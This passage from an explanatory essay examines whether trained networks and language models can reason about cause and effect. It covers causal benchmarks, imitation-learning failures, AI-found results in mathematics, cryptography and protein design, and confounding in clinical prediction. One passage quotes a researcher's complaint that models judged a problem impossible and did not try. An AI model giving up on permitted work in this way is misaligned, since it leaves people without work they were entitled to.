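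We would expect a model that recites facts to drift back to the real world, so this part of the study is somewhat relevant to the parrot argument. The overall scores are much less relevant. An answer can score low because it left out a step its author considered obvious. Recitation could still produce a high score, because the questions came from public websites where people had often discussed the answers.

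### Training on causal problems

A program that generates causal problems for testing language models can also generate them for training. CauSim, which Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar published in May 2026, builds structural causal models as runnable computer programs and makes them gradually more complex. It then describes each one in ordinary language and checks the description by translating it back into a program. The CauGym problems in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) involve calculating probabilities in randomly generated causal graphs. For some problems, the right answer is that a necessary condition is missing.

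Such training might only give a model more to recite. Zečević and colleagues expected this of fine-tuning in general, because the model would learn correlations among the causal facts in the new data. RoBERTa's results on Corr2Cause fit their prediction, since it did poorly when the same problems were reworded. But RoBERTa was a small model trained on questions with very uniform wording. Training on varied graphs and descriptions should make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising familiar phrasing.

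Even if the training works, it may not teach everything a causal analysis requires. As Leban and colleagues point out, CauSim gives the model the mechanisms and tests whether it can work out what follows from them, whereas their own exam supplies only a story and data. A model could become very good at the first task and still fail to notice that irrigation subsidies provide no evidence about farms that never irrigate. Problems from a single generator can also share wording and structure that a model learns as shortcuts, much as image networks learned the backgrounds at familiar camera traps. Training a model on one generator's problems and testing it on another's would help show how much transfers.

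## Tests in which models run their own experiments

In the tests described so far, language models analysed data that somebody else had collected. A model that can act can run its own experiments. With the panel of two lamps, for example, it can force the left lamp on and see how often the right one comes on. The results are interventional data, so the causal hierarchy theorem no longer prevents the model from learning how the left lamp affects the right one. This is why Pearl placed reinforcement learning above the first level of his ladder.

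A model that runs its own experiments has to deal with noisy results. For example, a lamp that comes on half the time has about a 5% chance of coming on in at least eight of ten trials. There may also be too many possible experiments to run them all. A panel with 25 switches has 300 pairs of switches, so an experimenter with 15 trials has to choose them well.

### Repairing a failing system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task of this kind. Each model worked as an agent, with a program that repeatedly prompted it for an action, carried out the action and returned the result. In the main test, ACED-Repair, the agent has to recommend a fix for a drop in the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre.

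Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A few of the controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and units are realistic, but a program assigns the roles at random, so a model trained on a lot of text about greenhouses can't infer from the names which control to adjust.

The agent can measure 400 units of the system as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It has 15 such experiments and 32 turns in total, and can write code to analyse the data. On each turn, it sees only the latest result and its own notes.

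The score for a recommended fix is

B = (U(recommended fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

where U is the average true output, which the agent never sees. It sees a reported output that usually, but not always, follows the true one. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In one greenhouse, raising irrigation from about 12 to 26 pulses a day increases the typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a recommendation has to achieve about 1,005 to pass.

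The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, listing the signals that merely correlate with the output, and stating whether raising each lever helps or hurts. An answer is accepted only if the fix passes and the explanation scores at least 0.8.

Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra gave accepted answers for 43% of the 54 systems used for the comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol for 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

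The systems have nine causal structures, each designed so that a fix picked from correlations and not tested will fail. The table shows how often each model's fix passed, regardless of how the model explained it.

| Structure | What a correct fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
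| The records leave out some units | Comparing experiments instead of records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving the lever the other way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| One setting gives the only access to a hidden cause | Finding that setting and the right dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves only the reported output | Ignoring that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The effect peaks at a middling dose | Finding that dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
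| Two independent causes | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combining them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating by subgroup and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-6 percentages come from only 18 attempts per structure, while those for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 60. Even so, two structures stand out, because no model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had them. Both need a fix with two separate parts. Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact subgroup policy three times, but left out the fix for the other cause each time.

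A simple script did nearly as well as the best model. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the settings by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best values for one or two of them. The script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for random experiments.

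The script has no causal graph. It uses correlations to choose what to test and experiments to find what works. A working fix is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about the mechanism. Acceptance is better evidence, because the script could not explain the problems well. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the script kept all its data in memory. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

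### Where the investigations fail

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were a final answer, so Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of first-run investigations that reached each point.

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
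|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

Most open-weight models tested a lever on its own in fewer than half of the systems. Claude Opus 5.5 often didn't try the direction that would have helped, possibly in part because of misleading correlations. The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever but often missed the right dose or a second control. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely misread a successful experiment.

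Some of these failures have little to do with causation. An agent can know which variable to change but run out of experiments before finding how much to change it. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15. Results also vary by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems.

Agents do much better when somebody else has decided what to compare. A companion test, ACED-Query, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether one variable affects another. The agent can run experiments but has only four turns. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, while nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% with a version that let it run code, yet almost never repaired a system in the main test. Scores also depend a lot on the software. GPT-6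 Astra scored 94% with the code-running version and 62% with one that split the work into separate stages.

### Similar results elsewhere

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, found a similar gap when agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received results from trials that changed one variable and held the rest fixed, and it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the trials let the other variables respond, it succeeded in only 9, because an indirect cause then changes the outcome too. In its own experiments, it seldom held the other variables fixed. GPT-6 Astra did so without being told and found exactly the right causes every time. Three other models ran controlled experiments when given written instructions, but their success rates were only 87%, 73% and 40%.

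The paper attributes 94% of errors in systems with linear effects to poor experimental design, but that figure leaves out the observational data that agents also collected. No variable is hidden in this benchmark, so a regression that adjusts for the right variables can find the direct causes without any experiment. If agents get credit for every answer that such a regression could have found in their data, the share falls to 31%. A script that used only regression on observational data succeeded in 296 of 300 trials, while six language models with larger budgets succeeded in a combined 16 of 48. In most of their failures, the agents had enough data for a regression to give the answer but never ran one.

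*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent can predict well with a poor grasp of cause and effect. Agents had to predict the frequency of a simulated crystal from its other properties. With observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored only 0.47 out of 1. An agent can fit an equation for the frequency without knowing how the other properties affect one another. When GPT-5.2 could also intervene, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Agents also tended to stop too early, leaving about half of their interventions unused. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against its own data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

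Experiments help less when the results are filtered. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones but can inspect the damage only on drones that return. In some scenarios a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent might conclude that it should strengthen the antenna, which lowers the survival rate. The best of 30 models reached a survival rate of 68%, when 78% to 85% was possible. Removing the filter raised the agents' average from 64% to 73%. The study didn't include any GPT-6 model.

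One such benchmark is not yet informative. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) report that a classical algorithm scored 42.7% at recovering causal graphs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, compared with 23.6% for a random graph. They present the results as a calibration exercise.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Language models can experiment even though they learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed how passive training could produce this ability. A network trained on records of somebody else's experiments can learn a procedure for finding causes, and then use it on a system it has never seen.

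Researchers trained a transformer to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five variables, A to E, each with a new causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The transformer learned only to predict the expert's actions and never acted during training.

In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E came through D. When asked to increase E, the trained network earned close to the maximum reward because it had run the experiments and detected the new link. It would have failed if it had only memorised which variables mattered in training. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

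The hierarchy theorem allows this because the training records contained interventions, and the network got its information about the new link from its own experiments during the test. It had learned a method from its training. In further tests, it learned to experiment on only the five relevant variables out of ten, even when those five had never appeared together in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, and only two of the three properties were ever the answer. Chinchilla could solve new cases where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

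Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads the paper. Zečević and colleagues had expected language models to recite causal facts without generalising. These experiments show that a network can imitate a procedure and still reach conclusions absent from its training data. However, the systems were small, and the expert always chose its experiments well. Current language models also receive training in which they act and earn rewards, so the ACED results can't show how much of these models' skill came from text alone.

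### The brake light

Imitation can also fail badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours this mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it will agree with the driver in 99% of frames. More recordings from the same driver won't reveal the problem. But when the network drives the car, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never stops.

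This confuses an effect of braking with a cause, so giving a network more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator in which some networks also received the car's recent path as input. They predicted the human driver's actions on recordings held back from training better than networks without that input did. But when they drove, they covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they displayed the player's previous action on the screen.

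Their remedy uses interventions. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. Then they either let it act using different subsets and see which earn the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving networks that stay stopped because stopped cars usually stay stopped, and robots that repeat their last action or largely ignore changes to their written instructions. It reports that no remedy designed for one of these cases has been shown to work on another. Some researchers attribute these failures to feedback instead of causal confusion, because a network's own mistakes lead it into situations that the expert never recorded. The two explanations are compatible, since the brake light misleads the network only once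 the network controls the brake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes similar confusion in robots whose reward function came from human preferences, even when it was based on many comparisons.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

The driving network fails because it has an input it should ignore, but a network can also fail because the recordings leave out something the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In the recordings, whoever opens box 1 finds a prize, so P(prize | box 1) is 100%. A network that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, but the correct probability, P(prize | do(box 1)), is 50%.

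With repeated choices, the error can compound. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a network trained on the expert's games pulls arm 3, and it doesn't pay out. That failure is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm as if it isn't. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. A network that treats its own pull as if the expert had made it therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best every time arm 3 fails to pay out.

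| Failures of arm 3 in a row | Probability that arm 3 is best, counting the network's choices as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, a model that made this mistake pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best. The middle column is the right answer to the question the network was trained on, because anyone who watches an expert pull arm 3 repeatedly should conclude that arm 3 is good. A perfect regression on the expert's games would therefore produce this behaviour.

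The same thing can happen in a conversation, because a language model predicts its next sentence from text that includes its earlier ones. If it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat that sentence as evidence that they are. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's messages or other observations contain enough information about what the model doesn't know.

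They also propose a training method that avoids the error. The network chooses an action, the expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and the network carries on from its own choice. This requires an expert during training. In general, no number of recordings alone is enough without assumptions about what the expert knew.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) later described both failures as cases of hidden confounding. In the driving example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light is linked to the braking that follows. In the slot machine example, the confounder is the expert's knowledge of the best arm.

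This also explains why imitation worked for Lampinen and colleagues. Their expert started without knowing each system's causal graph and learned it through experiments visible to the network, so the expert had no knowledge of the system that was hidden from the network.

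## New results in mathematics, cryptography and biology

Lampinen and colleagues could have worked out every answer that the network in their experiments reached. The network that learned to add on a clock face gave answers it had not been shown, but anyone could have worked those out too. In 2026, AI systems produced results that no person had found. These results are a harder test of the idea that a network trained to fit data can only restate that data.

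### A proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

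A much simpler equation, dy/dt = y² − 2y, illustrates the problem. The y² term makes y grow faster as it gets larger, while the −2y term damps it. If y starts at 1, it shrinks towards zero, but if it starts at 3, it becomes infinite after about 0.55 units of time. In a real fluid, viscosity does the damping, and for about 90 years nobody could show whether it is always strong enough to prevent infinite values.

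OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can speed up without limit while its energy stays finite. One of the official versions of the problem allows such a force. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The hard part was making the terms of the equation grow enormous and still cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

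OpenAI used a large team of agents that ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that blowup is impossible, and others that it happens. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used a coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start.

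Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the final statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

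According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, while OpenAI denies having seen their work. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. But by OpenAI's account, the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes, so the training data still would not have included the finished proof.

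### An attack on a signature scheme

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. One such scheme, HAWK, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Its security depended on how hard it is to find hidden structure in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

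*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. Experts had already examined HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a scheme with 128 bits of strength, halving reduces an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. The attack exploits a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had used before (The Hacker News, 2026).

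Anthropic released a program that recovers secret keys for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone can check the attack by generating a pair of keys, giving the program only the public one, and seeing whether it returns a secret key that works. The evidence for larger versions is mathematical analysis, which HAWK's designers evidently found convincing. They withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

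Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. This result is closer to published work, since it speeds up an existing attack by removing the need to guess among 256 possibilities.

The researcher seems to have contributed mainly persistence to some of this work. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint from one prompt that models "think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". We would expect roughly that reluctance from a system that repeats expert opinion, but we wouldn't expect such a system to produce the attack on HAWK, which the experts didn't know about.

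### Deduction and causal knowledge

The blowup proof and the attack on HAWK were new, but both follow from information that was already published. The proof follows from the equations and the ordinary axioms of mathematics, and the attack relies on a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that was present when the designers published the scheme. A system that reasons well enough can reach such conclusions without new observations.

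Conclusions about causes, by contrast, often don't follow from the available observations. Ten thousand agents could study the observer's notes on the panel with two lamps for a year and never work out the wiring, because the notes don't imply it, and even a system skilled at deduction can derive only what its premises imply.

Deduction is still part of causal reasoning. Given the equations of a structural causal model, predicting the result of an intervention means working out what they imply. The blowup theorem has this form, since it is about what the Navier–Stokes equations predict if a particular force acts on a fluid at rest. But people supplied those equations, and the prediction is false of real water, which can't move infinitely fast. The theorem shows where the equations stop describing a fluid, but finding out what the fluid does instead would take physics.

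These results refute the general claim that a model fit to training data can only restate that data, but not the narrower conjecture by Zečević and colleagues that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the relevant causal fact. Like the ACED results, they can't show how much of the models' skill came from text alone.

### Proteins that nobody had made

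Biology offers a more direct test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. Someone who designs a new protein to bind a target is predicting the result of an intervention, P(binds | do(make this protein)). A laboratory can then make the protein and test whether it binds.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such a test. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five human target proteins and designed small proteins to bind them, using only reasoning and code that it wrote itself. The company Onava made 322 of these designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, including at least one for each target. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that one target had 18 successes and another had only one.

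GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes. A specialised network called SolubleMPNN then chose amino acids that should fold into those shapes, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped select which candidates to make. The 10.9% therefore measures the whole procedure. To find GPT-6.2's share, one would have to give the same three networks shapes from another source. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), makes a rough comparison with RFdiffusion, a specialised network for generating shapes, whose original paper reported a 19% success rate, but the two studies used partly different targets.

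In further tests, the GPT-6 models rewrote the amino acids of existing proteins:

| Task | Starting point | Made and tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a new small protein | Structure of the target | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Redesign the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | Known binders | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesign fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | Known binders | 272 | 179 (66%) |

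The higher rates are less impressive than they look, because the original proteins already bound their targets and a modest change may leave that ability intact. Another result suggests that the general models have not learned much about folding itself. OpenAI's best internal model scored an average of 0.38 at predicting a protein's structure from its amino acids, where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2 scored 0.93. OpenAI also warns that some of its scores on computer benchmarks may partly reflect memorisation, because the structures were public.

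*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used the general models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview studied each target, chose which part of it to aim at, installed and ran publicly available design programs, and ranked the results. The specialised programs generated the shapes and the amino acid sequences. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to running such a project, but took no part in design decisions.

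Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Claude was instructed to discard candidates that resembled known proteins, so copying is unlikely to explain the results. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. This suggests Claude's choices mattered, though Claude could also read reports from such competitions, which may have given it an advantage over the entrants.

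How much of the credit belongs to specialised models matters a great deal for judging GPT-6.2, but less for deciding whether trained networks hold causal knowledge, because the specialised models are neural networks too. SolubleMPNN, for instance, learned by minimising cross-entropy to predict the amino acids in known proteins from their shapes. Whichever network gets the credit, a network that learned by reducing prediction error helped to predict the results of interventions that nobody had carried out.

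Regression can do this because confounding is a small problem here. A protein's amino acids largely determine its shape, and a given chain behaves much the same in a test tube whether it evolved or a chemist designed it. So P(Y|X) is close to P(Y|do(X)), as it is when a coin toss decides whether to force the left lamp on. Chains unlike those in its training data are still a serious difficulty for a network, but it doesn't have to separate causes from correlations as it would with hospital records.

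The protein results are therefore direct evidence against the claim that networks can't predict the effects of actions, though they come from a field that suits networks unusually well. The prediction is also narrow, because what a protein would do inside a patient depends on much more than whether it sticks to its target on a laboratory sensor. OpenAI published no data on how tightly its proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

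### Whether search did the work

A sceptic could reply that the networks contain very little knowledge and that the results come from search. A program that generates enough candidates and keeps whatever passes a check will eventually find something new, even if it picks the candidates at random.

There was certainly a lot of search. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) while working on Navier–Stokes, and The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* puts the likely cost in the millions of dollars. Repetition on that scale can turn a small chance into a good one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability

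1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The real agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but the calculation shows why a company might run so many.

If a proof needs 100 steps and there are 10 plausible options at each, a blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Even if every one of the 130 billion tokens had been a complete candidate, the search could have covered all the possibilities for only 11 steps. The network must have proposed steps far better than random, and it can only have got that ability from training.

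The agents found their proof before it was translated into Lean, so the formal checker that approved it can't have guided them to it, which also counts against the sceptic. They could run code during the search, and they surely criticised each other's work, but those checks relied on the same network's judgement. People also steered the search by choosing which problems to pursue and which ideas to pass on.

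Search on this scale isn't always necessary. OpenAI had earlier disproved a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said the result came from a general-purpose model, not a system built to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

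The sceptic is right that checking makes an unreliable system much more useful. If 99 of 100 attempted attacks on HAWK fail, the researcher can discard them, so a checked result requires less trust in the model that produced it. But a program that tests whether a key works doesn't indicate that the lattice has an unused symmetry, so the idea for the attack has to come from elsewhere.

In the protein experiments, the models settled on their new binders before anyone made them in the laboratory, so the success rates measure the models' predictions rather than the number of attempts. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects of this kind had to test between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that bound. During the design process, Claude could check its designs only with networks that predict structures, and it ranked them largely by those networks' scores. Of the designs it ranked first,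 49% bound, compared with 27% overall.

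## Clinical prediction and the conditions for trusting an output

Confounding is a serious problem for models that learn from hospital records, though it was a small one for the networks that helped to design proteins. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient seems, so the treatment and the outcome often share causes that nobody recorded. A prediction can also change the outcome by changing what a doctor does next.

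### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The usual measure of such accuracy is AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

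The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients, because the readable rules produced by a less accurate method included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective. If hospitals had used the rule to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

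The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could find the weight responsible and change it.

The problem is therefore not specific to neural networks. About twenty years after the project, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. A missing result for one blood test lowered it too, presumably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

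An expert can delete the asthma term, but this doesn't reveal how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient with asthma who stayed at home. The records contain little information about this because such patients usually received intensive care.

### X-rays that identified the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

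Much of the first score probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. When the team tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 and 0.733.

Another network, trained to recognise where an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

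Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients to test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. Each set had equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the rate at each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
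| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the performance gap was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

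DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same fault in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals, because they had learned shortcuts instead of signs of disease. This was very likely to happen because developers had often taken their training images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another.

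These networks are old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. But the studies also point to a limit of testing in new hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the patient's chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well on test images from every hospital, yet miss untreated patients in an emergency department who still need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good result on external data doesn't guarantee that a network relies on signs of disease.

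### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can harm patients even if it uses no shortcut and stays accurate in the hospital where it was trained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

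To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive that long with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

While the hospital treats everyone, 350 patients with slow-growing tumours and 250 with fast-growing ones survive. Under the new policy, the figures are 350 and 150, so 100 more patients die. The model gives only two different predictions, one for each kind of tumour, which makes its AUC easy to calculate:

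AUC = ½ P(slow | survived) + ½ P(fast | died)

Before the change, the AUC is ½ × 350/600 + ½ × 250/400, or 0.60. Afterwards, it is ½ × 350/500 + ½ × 350/500, or 0.70. The model seems to have improved because withholding the treatment widened the gap between the two groups. The opposite policy, treating only the fast-growing tumours, would have kept all 600 survivors alive with half as much radiotherapy, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

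The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model identifies 500 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 500 with a 10% risk, and doctors begin giving the first group a drug that halves their risk.

| Use of the model | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding radiotherapy from patients with short predicted survival | 400 deaths | 500 deaths | 0.60 | 0.70 |
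| Giving a drug to people with a high predicted risk | 200 heart attacks | 125 heart attacks | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged models by their AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the useful one.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never harms any group, and doctors give it only to patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC cannot fall. This holds if the hospital used to treat everyone, in which case the policy takes a helpful treatment away from some patients, and also if it used to treat no one, in which case the policy gives it to some. The proof assumes that the model divides patients into just two groups and that the hospital used to treat both alike. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, so the paper shows that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

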